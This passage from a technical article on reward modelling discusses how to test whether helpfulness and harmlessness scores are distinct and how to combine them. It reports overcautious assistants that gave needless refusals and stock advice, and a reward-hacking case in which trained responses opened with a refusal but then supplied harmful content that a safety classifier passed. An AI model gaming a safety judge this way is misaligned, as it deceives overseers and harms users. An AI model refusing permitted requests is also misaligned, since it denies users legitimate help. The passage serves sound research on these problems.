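If length affects both scores, a *partial correlation* estimates how they would correlate without length's linear effect. The formula is the same as for the correlation after subtracting ArmoRM's verbosity score, with length in place of verbosity. In the invented examples below, length creates a correlation in the first row and hides one in the second.

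| Length and helpfulness | Length and harmlessness | Scores, before adjustment | Scores, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.47 |

In the first row, the product of the two correlations with length is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20, which accounts for all of the observed correlation. In the second, length contributes +0.25, so the numerator is −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35. Dividing by √((1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.25)) = 0.75 gives a partial correlation of −0.47, whereas the scores would look nearly unrelated from the raw correlation of −0.10 alone.

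The tester should centre length within each prompt, as with the scores, and calculate the partial correlation separately for harmful and benign prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found that pooling prompts can make a correction look much better than it is. They applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all responses to one set of prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the correlation became negative for the four newer models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before.

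Unreliable labels also weaken the adjustment. Suppose tone correlates at 0.6 with both scores and fully explains their correlation of 0.36. If the tone labels have a reliability of 0.5, their correlation with each score is only 0.42, and the partial correlation is 0.22 instead of 0. A tester could mistake this 0.22 for a real relation between helpfulness and harmlessness. The problem doesn't affect length, because a computer can count tokens exactly, but it would affect the unstable sentiment and eloquence labels in *SEAL*.

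### Biases that persist in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four strong recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. For each school maths problem in a set, they took an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a verbose version of the correct one (about 480 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the result for verbose solutions after a correction for length.

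| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it does score long solutions higher. It is also the later model in *SEAL*, which makes the lack of a length feature there more serious. The four newer models tend to score verbose solutions lower, probably because their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Some of this apparent penalty for verbosity might instead come from mistakes that the rewriting introduced.

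The correction works on the reward model's internal state at the last token. Fein and colleagues averaged this state over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. For each new response with internal state **h**, they then removed the component along that direction:

**h**′ = **h** − (pᵀ**h**)p.

The reward model calculates its score from **h**′ as usual. The correction brought verbose accuracy closer to concise accuracy for all five models, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

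A similar correction worked for expressions of uncertainty. Before the correction, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered average accuracy by 22.6 points. Afterwards, the penalty was close to zero. This bias could matter a lot when comparing helpfulness and harmlessness scores if hedging lowers the first but, as a sign of caution, raises the second, though nobody seems to have tested that.

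Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A tester therefore can't assume that every confound can be subtracted.

To use the correction in a validity test, a researcher would find the length direction in each reward model separately, remove it, and recalculate the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Maths problems are a sensible source for these directions because their solutions contain no refusals, which the correction might otherwise remove along with length.

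### When adjustment removes real signal

All of these adjustments assume that the feature isn't part of helpfulness or harmlessness. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that this may not hold for length. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and some users ask for them, so zero correlation between length and reward may be the wrong target.

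Over-adjustment could distort a validity test most when the prompts are harmful. If someone asks for instructions for making a weapon, a longer answer usually contains more detail, which makes it more helpful (in the sense of serving the request) and more harmful. Suppose two perfect scores correlate at −0.70 on such prompts, and length correlates at 0.8 with helpfulness and −0.7 with harmlessness. The partial correlation, controlling for length, is only −0.33. The tester would wrongly conclude that length had produced much of the conflict, because length was measuring the detail that caused it.

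Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for structure are an example of over-adjustment. The reward models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models' preferences conflicted with theirs in only 12.6% of cases. After the extra training against lists, that figure rose to 17.3%. Conflict over sycophancy also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured it less often than people did.

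A tester can check for length bias by adding padding to one copy of an answer and the same number of words of useful detail to another. A score that rises only with the detail isn't biased towards length, even if it correlates strongly with length in ordinary data. The tester can also calculate the correlation between human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness for the same responses, controlling for length. If adjusting for length changes this correlation as much as it changes the reward models' correlation, length is probably part of the constructs.

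When subtracting a feature from a reward makes the assistant worse, Lamparth and colleagues suggest that developers try subtracting only a fraction of it. If some fraction improves the assistant, the original correction was too large. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Even a justified correction can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, used a reward model of overall preference and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens in each response. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one, averaged over four training runs.

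| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect *reward bias substitution*. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for the penalised models. Hedging adds words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so training with a length penalty discourages caveats in two ways.

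Calculating a partial correlation doesn't train anything, so it can't cause substitution. But a low partial correlation doesn't prove that length-adjusted scores are safe to train on, because they could still be strongly related on the confident, terse responses that training may produce. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of an assistant's responses after it has been trained on the corrected reward.

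### General quality and a shared starting network

Some positive correlation between the scores may be legitimate, as on the question about combining painkillers. Forcing the correlation to zero on such prompts would make the harmlessness score worse.

Two reward models can also agree because they started from the same network. Touvron and colleagues started both of Meta's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would retain its knowledge, but this also gives both scores the same blind spots and biases. Fein and colleagues found some evidence of such biases in all five reward models, whose scores correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but were between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. If a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model inherit the same bias toward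 a style, responses in that style will score higher on both.

Editing answers can help separate legitimate quality from inherited taste. Correcting a dangerous mistake in the painkiller answer should raise both scores, while correcting the amount of sugar in a cake recipe should raise only helpfulness. Polishing the prose around the councillor's office address should not change the harmlessness score. If that score rises as much for the polished prose as for the corrected medical advice, it is responding to something other than harm.

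A second check is to change the starting network. Suppose that, after correction for unreliability, the two scores correlate at 0.40 on benign prompts when both models start from the same network and at 0.15 when they start from different ones. The difference of 0.25 suggests that some of the overlap is inherited from the shared network. The remaining 0.15 could be general quality, especially if human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlate by about the same amount, but it could also come from biases that both networks learned from similar text. Pairing one of Tanwar and Atanasova's GPT-2 helpfulness models with one of their SmolLM2 harmlessness models would provide this comparison without new training.

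## Using the two scores once the test is done

Reinforcement learning needs one reward per response, so developers with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores have to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted sum, but if the scores failed the test, changing the weight doesn't have the effect the developers expect.

### What a failed test does to a weighted sum

Let R again be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. In the worst case, the helpfulness score is −R + e₁ and the harmlessness score is R + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are noise. With weight w on harmlessness, the reward is

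w(R + e₂) + (1 − w)(−R + e₁) = (2w − 1)R + noise.

w only sets how strongly the reward favours refusing, though the developers may think of it as the importance of avoiding harm. Training increases refusals if w is above 0.5 and reduces them if w is below 0.5. If w is exactly 0.5, the reward is only noise.

Developers usually also penalise the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength k, the best assistant gives each response its original probability times e^(reward/k), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. If the noise is similar for refusals and answers, training therefore multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^((2w−1)/k) on every prompt, harmful or benign.

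The table shows the resulting refusal rates when k = 0.25 and the assistant originally refuses 50% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones. In the valid pair, helpfulness still falls with every refusal, but harmlessness rises only when the assistant refuses a harmful request.

| Weight on harmlessness | Scores track refusal, harmful | Scores track refusal, benign | Valid pair, harmful | Valid pair, benign |
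|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 1.5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 45% | 88% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 73% | 96% | 6.9% |

Putting more weight on the harmlessness score makes the assistant safer with little downside for benign users, provided the two scores are a valid pair. If the scores track refusal instead, no weight can increase refusals of harmful requests while reducing refusals of benign ones.

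Most real pairs probably lie in between. Let b again be the harmlessness score's preference for refusal on benign prompts, as a fraction of its preference on harmful ones. Refusing a benign request changes the reward by wb − (1 − w), which is positive if w is above 1/(1 + b). Refusing a harmful request raises the reward if w is above 0.5. The useful weights are therefore between 0.5 and 1/(1 + b), provided the developers have scaled the two scores so that refusing a harmful request moves both by the same amount. This range is 0.50 to 0.77 for b = 0.3, and 0.50 to 0.58 for the rough estimate of b = 0.71 from Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models. A pure refusal detector has no useful weight.

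*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests for AI agents. If a test uses the same record of refusals to measure both harm avoidance and task completion, refusing more improves one result only by worsening the other, so the apparent trade-off between safety and task completion is an artefact of the measurement. This is only partly true for chat responses, because refusing a harmful request does withhold something the user wanted.

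### Over-optimised harmlessness in 2022

Bai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Early in their project, many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

The reward came from one model trained on both kinds of comparison, so there was no explicit weight w, and the balance depended partly on the mix of prompts used in training. On red-teaming prompts, the assistant's rewards had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while on helpfulness prompts they were still within the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

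A stock refusal probably scored very well for harmlessness, so the assistant only had to learn to recognise harmful requests, which the researchers thought was easier than learning to be helpful. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because if refusing is already the least harmful response, the assistant has nothing better to learn.

Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Like lowering w, this shifts the balance without improving how well the reward model scores harm. The proposed longer-term remedy was to have workers choose the best response to a harmful request instead of the worst. In early trials, this had sometimes confused workers, who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour but had to pick the *least* harmful response.

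### Switching between the scores

To train Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues rewarded each response with one of the two scores instead of a weighted sum. They tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They rescaled the result before training.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but the threshold missed 45% of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). On an untagged prompt, a missed response gets its helpfulness score as the reward. For example, the Ponzi scheme explanation has a safety score of 0.21, so without a tag its reward before rescaling would be its helpfulness score, 0.98.

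For untagged prompts, this method needs a safety score that separates safe from unsafe responses at one fixed threshold. The score's ranking of two safe responses matters little, because the helpfulness score decides between them.

On tagged prompts, the reward ignores helpfulness, so the safety score has to do much more. If the prompt is benign but sensitive, a score that tracks refusal will reward needless refusals. This could have happened with the dessert question, where the safety score rose as the responses moved towards refusal. Even a perfect measure of harm would be inadequate here, because it would give a good answer and a needless refusal the same reward. So the safety score has to include some helpfulness, which makes it less distinct from the helpfulness score. Touvron and colleagues found that mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training especially improved its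 accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

### Limiting the average cost

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues treat harm as a limit to respect. Write h for the helpfulness score and C for the cost, which is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. The objective is to

maximise E[h] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where E is the average over prompts and the assistant's responses, and d sets how strict the limit is. They would have preferred to require a cost of at most zero for every single response, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. With an average, many very safe responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

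To keep the average cost under a limit, the developers train the assistant on h − λC, where h is the helpfulness score and C is the cost, and adjust λ during training. λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The reward at any moment is still a weighted sum, but the developers choose the cost limit instead of the weight.

Adjusting λ automatically does not make up for invalid scores. Suppose both scores only track refusal, so that the cost is +1 for every answer and −1 for every refusal, and helpfulness falls with each refusal. If the assistant refuses a share q of all requests, the average cost is 1 − 2q, so the limit requires q ≥ (1 + d)/2. Helpfulness is highest at the smallest q that meets this condition. With d = 0.2, the assistant refuses 60% of requests, and neither score is better when the refused requests are the harmful ones.

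The actual cost model was better than that, and so were the results. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the project's evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings, computed from wins and losses as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human evaluators' comparisons. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight.

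The gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the assistant had only learned to refuse. But the evaluation prompts came largely from harm categories and red-teaming, and the paper doesn't report needless refusals separately. That omission matters because the project's cost model scored refusals better on about 65% of benign XSTest prompts. *HIPO* (2026), which presents a newer constrained method, does report needless refusals. With a system prompt that forbids harmful help but allows safe educational answers, its trained model refused 8.6% of benign queries, compared with 28.1% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

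### Choosing a remedy

If the test finds a problem, the right remedy depends on which part of the test failed.

| Test result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness score prefers refusals on benign prompts | Training data rarely penalise needless refusals | Add benign prompts with the refusal as the rejected response |
| Scores do badly on each other's labels, and the two sets of labels cover different prompts | Quality and source of prompts change together | Label the same responses for both qualities and retrain |
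| Each score works only on its own kind of prompt | Each model has seen only one kind | Train jointly on both kinds |
| Harmlessness score agrees with people about some harms but not others | One number averages several qualities | Replace it with narrower scores, such as privacy and violence |
| Human ratings of the two qualities also correlate near +1 or −1 | The definitions overlap | Change the definitions or report one score |
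| Low reliability or wide intervals | The test is inconclusive | Collect more labels or prompts before deciding |

**Adding benign prompts** is the most direct way to address needless refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that safety training teaches a model to refuse when it sees certain cues, some of which are harmless words that happened to occur in harmful requests. The added prompts should contain these same words, because benign prompts about cake recipes, for example, would do little to weaken their effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls adding such prompts the most straightforward approach, but says that simple changes to training haven't brought substantial improvements. Both papers are about assistants, and reward models may respond differently.

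Developers can add too many benign-prompt pairs in which the refusal is rejected. Suppose annotators chose the refusal as more harmless in 800 of 1,000 benign pairs. A reward model that fits these choices scores refusals higher by ln(800/200) = 1.39. Adding 600 similar pairs with the refusal rejected makes the count 800 to 800 and removes the advantage. Adding 2,000 instead makes it 800 to 2,200, and the model then scores refusals lower by 1.01. This penalty is correct if harmlessness means refusing only when the assistant should. If harmlessness means doing no harm, the penalty makes the harmlessness score partly a measure of helpfulness, and the two scores will correlate positively on benign prompts.

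**Labelling the same responses for both qualities** has a measured effect on assistants. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use a helpfulness ranking and a safety label for each response to set a target for every pair. The target is how much training should favour the more helpful response:

1.5 × (1 if the more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful one is safe) − α.

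With α = 0.5, the target is 1 if only the more helpful response is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is safe, and −1 if only the less helpful one is safe. Helpfulness therefore counts in a response's favour only if the response is safe. The table compares this method, BFPO, with DPO and IPO, two standard ways of training directly on preferences. All versions start from the same Mistral model, and higher numbers are better.

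| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness of generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only, DPO | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| Safety data only, DPO | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| Both, DPO | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| Both, IPO | 13.15 | 89.76 |
| Both, BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 |

Training on the mixed data with DPO produced the most helpful model but also the least harmless one. Comparing that model with BFPO exaggerates the value of the combined labels, because the two methods also use different losses. IPO, which uses a squared loss as BFPO does, scored only 5.5 points below BFPO on harmlessness.

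Joint training helped Tanwar and Atanasova's models separate harmful from benign prompts, but it produced only one score. It therefore suits developers who need a reward rather than separate measurements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

If the remedies fail, the honest choice is to report one score, because a harmlessness score that is mostly the helpfulness score reversed is not good evidence that two different things were measured.

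### Rewarding safe content instead of refusal

Some recent training methods evaluate whether the content of a response is safe rather than whether it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

OpenAI used one such method for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and use the product h × s as the reward. An unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal of a harmful request has a high s but a low h, so it also gets a low reward, unlike the stock refusals of 2022. A refusal that includes an explanation and useful alternatives can score well on both.

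Discriminant validity still matters when the scores are multiplied. If h were 1 − s, the reward would be s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5, so training would favour responses halfway between answering and refusing. OpenAI's two scores are also likely to overlap on harmful prompts, because its definition of helpfulness includes the user's wellbeing and gives credit for good refusals.

OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other with a new method. On prompts about illicit behaviour, people rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Automated graders scored responses to a wider range of prompts. By those scores, the new model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly benign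 or malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

Meta's WaltzRL gives a positive reward only if a response is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge both, and they count a refusal as needless only if the prompt is safe. The reward for refusing therefore depends on whether the prompt is harmful, as a valid harmlessness score should. A second model also suggests improvements to each draft. Unsafe responses fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one set of attacks, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on a set of borderline prompts. The reward doesn't explain all of the improvement, since adding the second model reduced both problems even without reinforcement learning.

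In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ask a commercial AI judge separate questions about harm, refusal and helpfulness. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the judged probability of harm. On all other prompts, it is a helpfulness score minus the probability of a refusal. The table gives results for two training runs of each model.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
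|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 28.7% | 1.7%, 3.3% | 24.0% | 2.7%, 11.7% |
| Needless refusals, XSTest | 8.0% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 8.4% | 24.4%, 10.4% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard (borderline prompts) | 28.7% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 17.9% | 70.2%, 26.6% |
| Preferred to original model on ordinary tasks | – | 59.4%, 53.2% | – | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Attacks succeeded far less often in all four runs, but refusals of borderline prompts rose in three of them, even though the reward directly penalised refusing benign prompts. Results varied so much between runs that a single run would have been misleading.

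Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how training can exploit a judge's tendency to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. They replaced the commercial judge with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and had a separate model check the responses. In one run, harmful responses that WildGuard passed with high confidence rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A second checking model missed nearly all of them, labelling only 18 of 310 unsafe.

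### What to report

A single correlation isn't enough for a reader to judge the test. A report should contain at least the following.

| Report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Definitions of both qualities, and the correlation they imply on these prompts | A correlation is too high or too low only in comparison with an expected value |
| Numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and of good and poor answers and refusals to each | The mix of prompts changes a pooled correlation |
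| Who or what wrote the responses, and who labelled them for each quality | Shared authors or annotators can create overlap |
| Starting network and full training data for each reward model | Even 10% of the other kind of data can change the result |
| Correlations within prompts, separately for harmful and benign ones, before and after correction, with reliabilities and intervals | Noise can make two scores look distinct |
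| The same correlations for human ratings | They show how far the qualities themselves are related |
| Each score's accuracy on both kinds of label | A low accuracy on the other label means little if the model also fails on its own |
| Average score gap between refusals and answers, for harmful and for benign prompts, with and without refusal phrases | This separates harm from refusal, and the decision to refuse from its wording |
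| Correlations before and after adjusting for length and tone | Adjustment can reveal a relation, hide one or remove real signal |
| Results for each kind of harm | An average can hide a kind that the score misses |

If developers have already trained an assistant on the scores, the report should also give the rule for combining them and, for several training runs, the assistant's helpfulness and its rates of unsafe responses and needless refusals. The checks on harm should not rely on the reward model. When Lee and colleagues rounded their judge's probabilities to 0 or 1, attacks on HarmBench still succeeded less often than before training, but the harm that the judge confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. They recommend using two independent judges and a human audit, and repeating the initial checks whenever the reward judge changes. The audit matters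 because automated checks can also overestimate harm. In their study, the checking models overestimated how much harm had slipped through by a factor of seven to nine.
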